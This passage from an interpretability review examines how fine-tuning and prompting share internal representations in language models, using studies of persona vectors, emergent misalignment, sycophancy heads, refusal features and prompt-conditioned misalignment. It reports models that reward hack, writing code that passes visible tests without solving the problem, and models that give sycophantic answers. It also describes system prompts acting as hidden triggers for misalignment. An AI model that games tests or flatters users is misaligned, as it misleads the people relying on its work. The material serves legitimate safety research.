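A persona vector is a simpler tool that needs no autoencoder. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait, such as cruelty. The researcher prompts the model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and subtracts the average activations:

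$$v = \bar h_{\text{show}} - \bar h_{\text{suppress}}$$

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how these vectors, which come entirely from prompts, also predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. The prediction is based on how far fine-tuning moves the average activation along $v$. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that this distance correlates strongly with how much of the trait the model then shows.

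Researchers have also proposed monitoring a model by measuring activations along $v$ while it runs. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes a limit that the persona-vector paper itself acknowledges. The correlations between these readings and the model's behaviour come mostly from differences between types of prompt, and they shrink once prompt type is controlled for. For example, if half the system prompts ask for cruelty and half for kindness, the cruel prompts produce both higher readings and crueller answers. The correlation over all prompts would then be high even if, among the prompts asking for cruelty, the readings did not predict which answers would be worst.

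This objection applies to monitoring and doesn't weaken the correlation across fine-tunes. However, that correlation doesn't establish causation. The persona-vector paper reports that when the researchers penalised movement along a trait's direction during training, the model still learned the trait along other directions.

### A subspace extracted before the fine-tuning

Nadaf tested whether a representation that prompts evoke is necessary for a trained behaviour to form. The model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment cannot show whether pre-training or later training created the representation.

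To extract it, Nadaf had the model write answers under a neutral system prompt, then read each answer twice. One reading followed a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless, and the other followed one that described the same speaker as careful. The answer's tokens were identical, so any difference in their activations came from what the prompt had said about the speaker. From 12 such contrasts in each of four domains, Nadaf kept the four strongest directions per domain. If the columns of $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the directions for two domains, their overlap is

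$$\frac{\lVert U_1^\top U_2 \rVert_F^2}{4}$$

which is 1 for identical subspaces and averages 0.0008 for random ones in a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide. The average overlap between domains was 0.513. Contrasts between writing styles overlapped even more across domains (0.801), but the shared persona directions lay mostly outside the shared style directions, with an overlap of 0.182.

Nadaf fixed this subspace before testing it on any misaligned model. Fine-tuning on harmful advice normally made 27.7% of answers misaligned.

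| Intervention on the subspace | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% when removing a random subspace |
| Add it to the original model's activations | up to 45.4% | none when adding a random vector |
| Remove it from the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% when removing nothing |

The first two rows are strong evidence that a representation measured with prompts is involved in the trained effect. The third row resembles Zhu and colleagues' result for Qwen3's thinking mode, where training moved the model within a subspace without needing to write into it directly. The first and third rows come from different fine-tunes, because in the gradient test Nadaf trained only the two kinds of matrix that write to the residual stream.

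Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, as its score for giving such advice in the training domain fell from 0.902 to zero. The intervention may therefore have prevented the model from representing any bad character, rather than only blocking the spread of misalignment. By contrast, Nadaf's summary of Drake and Eberstadt's work reports that removing a persona direction throughout a LoRA fine-tune on insecure code cut misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while the model still learned the narrow coding task.

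When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, misalignment fell by just 36%. Either the fine-tuned model also produces the behaviour through mechanisms outside the subspace, or removing the subspace at that stage is a weaker intervention.

### Do all misaligned fine-tunes use it?

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) replayed attention heads and measured how far each one moved the base model's residual stream towards misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in every fine-tune. Nadaf similarly found that the activations of three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice had moved in nearly the same direction, with a sharing score of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

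*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), however, reports that a misalignment direction extracted from one fine-tune transfers poorly to models trained on different datasets, and that removing it can, in extreme cases, increase misalignment. The format of the training data also mattered, since advice that resembled the test questions caused far more misalignment than code completions with the same underlying meaning.

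Fast recovery from misalignment is uncertain evidence for a single shared switch. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned GPT-4o with only 120 examples of secure code, but Rao and colleagues found that the nearly immediate recovery in their own experiments came largely from a difference in answer length. Once they matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned. Nadaf points out that the difference was in answers Rao's team had generated for the recovery phase, so it does not discredit other groups' data.

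There is good evidence that related fine-tunes of one model often shift a shared representation, but much weaker evidence that a single direction accounts for emergent misalignment wherever it occurs.

### Sycophancy heads before and after post-training

Reuse can also involve particular attention heads. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly until the user states a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They took the last token's state from the run without the opinion and patched it into the run with the opinion. The patch began to restore the right answer around layer 12, although the model does not select an answer until layer 17.

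A control prompt with no opinion and two answer labels swapped was used to separate the effect of the opinion from that of the answer. Heads from layer 17 onward affected both tests, so they probably retrieve answers in general. A group of earlier heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Patching the four strongest of these "opinion heads" cut sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5% on the selected questions. Eight of the top ten opinion heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, so these heads do more than copy a letter. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap dropped to four of ten.

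They then ran the test on the base model. It has no chat format, so they stated the wrong answer as a plain fact for both models.

| | Opinion heads | Answer heads |
|---|---|---|
| In the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects between the models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average effect of the tuned model's top ten, base → tuned | 0.051 → 0.116 | 0.117 → 0.118 |

Post-training seems to have left answer retrieval unchanged and strengthened heads that already responded to opinions. The doubling in the last row probably exaggerates this, because choosing heads for their strength in the tuned model makes the base model look weaker. Across all the early heads, the fitted slope was 1.33. The tuned model kept its chat format, which may account for some of the difference. The stronger heads may also be passing on changes from elsewhere in the network, with their own weights unchanged.

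### A direction that only the reasoning model uses

A representation can exist before fine-tuning but produce a particular behaviour only afterwards. Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning they stop partway through a solution and try something else. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version fine-tuned for reasoning.

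The base model and the reasoning model were given the same reasoning texts, and their layer 10 activations were recorded at tokens roughly 8 to 13 places before each instance of backtracking. Subtracting the overall average activation from the average at these tokens gave one vector per model, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model caused backtracking about as well as adding the reasoning model's own vector. Neither vector caused backtracking in the base model.

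The simplest explanation is that both models represent some property of the text that precedes a change of mind, perhaps uncertainty, but only the fine-tuned model later uses it to produce "Wait". Consistent with this, Ward and colleagues found with the logit lens that the vector did not directly raise the probability of such words. However, the vector was also active in much text without backtracking, and random noise had some effect too. Their measure counted only the words "wait" and "hmm". The vector is probably one of several signals involved.

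Given this result, the vector's failure to steer the base model does not prove that the base model lacks the representation. Replacing the base model's layers above layer 10 with the fine-tuned ones and then adding the vector would test whether those layers supply the step that the base model is missing.

### Old features in new contexts

Fine-tuning can also change when a feature becomes active. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them to the instruction-tuned versions. The share of variance the autoencoders failed to explain rose by only 7 to 8 percentage points, including the effect of switching from web text to chats. The autoencoders could also reconstruct activations that differed between the two models. At the 13–17% of tokens where the models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, the autoencoder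 still reconstructed the tuned model's activation better than substituting the base model's activation would have. The two models often activated quite different sets of features at those tokens.

A causal test of refusal in Gemma-2-2B began with two lists, one from the tuned model and one from the base model. Each list held the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, and only five features were on both. Each list was then combined into an approximation of the tuned model's refusal direction. Removing the approximation built from the tuned model's features reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing the one built from the base model's features reduced it only to about 70%.

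So the base model's dictionary contained the directions, but harmful requests did not activate the same ones before instruction tuning. The method is biased towards this conclusion to some extent, because an autoencoder trained on the base model can describe a change only in terms of features that model already had. A combination of 64 of the dictionary's 65,536 features reached a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the real refusal direction. The GPT-4o study has the same bias, since its dictionary also came from pre-training text. Galichin and colleagues also cite studies that trained autoencoders on both models at once and found features specific to the tuned model. Fine-tuning may well both reuse old features and create new ones.

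### One direction, two entry points

In a hypothetical 30-layer network, bad advice depends on how far the residual stream has moved along a direction $d$. Fine-tuning makes layer 6 add 2 units of $d$. A prompt has the same effect through layer 14, whose attention heads read the instruction and add 2 units.

| Intervention | Trained effect | Prompted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove $d$ after layer 20 | Gone | Gone |
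| Reset layer 6's write to its base value | Gone | Unchanged |
| Reset layer 14's write to its base value | Unchanged | Gone |

The features, vectors and subspaces in these studies show that trained and prompted effects can share representations somewhere in the middle of the network, but they are compatible with the effects arising there in quite different ways. A researcher can therefore be right to report a perfectly shared direction after comparing activations at layer 20, even though resetting the writes will reveal a double dissociation.

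Trained and prompted effects can also differ after the point where they meet. If a later component responds to its input along some vector $r$, a shift $v$ changes its response by $r^\top v$. In backtracking, $v$ is nearly the same in two models, but the response differs. Similar directions within one model can also have different effects. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.74 share 55% of their squared length, so a head that reads only the remaining 45% of one vector will respond to that vector and ignore the other. To establish a common pathway, researchers would have to check that the same later components respond to both shifts.

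### How the training prompt affects where a behaviour appears

Trained and prompted effects can also depend on each other. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked why a behaviour learned under one system prompt sometimes appears under all the others. They propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, and local personas that particular prompts evoke. If so, training under a prompt close to the default should change the model's behaviour in every context, whereas training under an unusual persona should have a more local effect.

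They trained 120 models, covering two base models, 15 system prompts and four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. For a training prompt $s$, the narrowness of the behaviour is

$$\Delta(s) = B(s) - \text{average of } B(s') \text{ over other prompts } s'$$

where $B$ is how strongly the trained model shows the behaviour under a given prompt. Before training, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model's middle-layer activations from their default position. This distance correlated with narrowness at 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

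To find where the behaviours depend on these activations, they patched the base model's states into the fine-tuned Qwen model, one layer at a time. They patched either the system prompt's tokens or the assistant header, the fixed tokens that open the model's turn. Patches in layers 11 to 19 of 36 had the largest effects. In a model trained to reward hack under "You are a helpful assistant", patching the header at layer 16 cut reward hacking from 72% to 46%. Behaviours that spread beyond their training prompt depended more on the header, while those confined to it depended more on the system prompt's tokens. Because each patch replaced the whole state at a layer, the results do not show which layer wrote the information.

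Zhao and colleagues then changed the distance on purpose. Before teaching the model a behaviour under a "playful mentor" prompt, they trained it to respond under that prompt as it would under another.

| Training before the main behaviour | Distance from default | Narrowness, sycophancy | Narrowness, reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor imitates "competitor" | 0.0137 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
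| Mentor imitates "angel" | 0.0106 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Mentor imitates default | 0.0014 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Control: "echo" imitates "amnesiac" | 0.0211 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

The reward-hacking results support the theory well. For sycophancy, the control also reduced narrowness substantially, so extra training of any kind probably explains part of that change. Holding the default persona fixed, by penalising changes in Qwen's responses under the default prompt, increased narrowness. Reward hacking under other prompts fell from 69.5% to 10.7%, while under the training prompt it rose slightly, from 69.0% to 74.2%.

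### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

The dependence between a fine-tune and a prompt $s$ can be measured as the difference between two prompted effects:

$$I(s) = [M(\text{fine-tuned}, s + x) - M(\text{fine-tuned}, x)] - [M(\text{base}, s + x) - M(\text{base}, x)]$$

$I$ is zero if the prompt has the same effect before and after training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found large values. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. On ordinary questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data, 22.3% were misaligned. The original model gave no misaligned answers under that prompt, so $I$ is about 22 percentage points.

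A prompt can trigger trained behaviour without containing a harmful request. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model also gave misaligned answers under "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", a prompt that had no such effect on the original model. In another experiment, a model trained to show a persona when instructed to adopt unexpected characters could also show it when instructed never to adopt them. The trained effect apparently depended more on the prompt's form or wording than on what it instructed the model to do.

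Even a default system prompt can become a trigger by accident. In an exploratory project, a researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 supposedly harmless conversations without noticing that the software had added "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" to every one. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time with that sentence in the prompt and 2.1% without it, while the original model gave none in either case. The gap appeared in all three training runs, but it came almost entirely from advice questions that the researcher had written. It was close to zero on the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment.

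Fine-tuning can also change how the model represents personas in general. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, gave Qwen3-235B many different persona prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning. Afterwards, the activations varied along fewer dimensions, most clearly in the final layers. Harmless fine-tuning did not have this effect. A prompted effect that researchers locate in a base model may therefore look different in its fine-tuned version, even with the same prompt.
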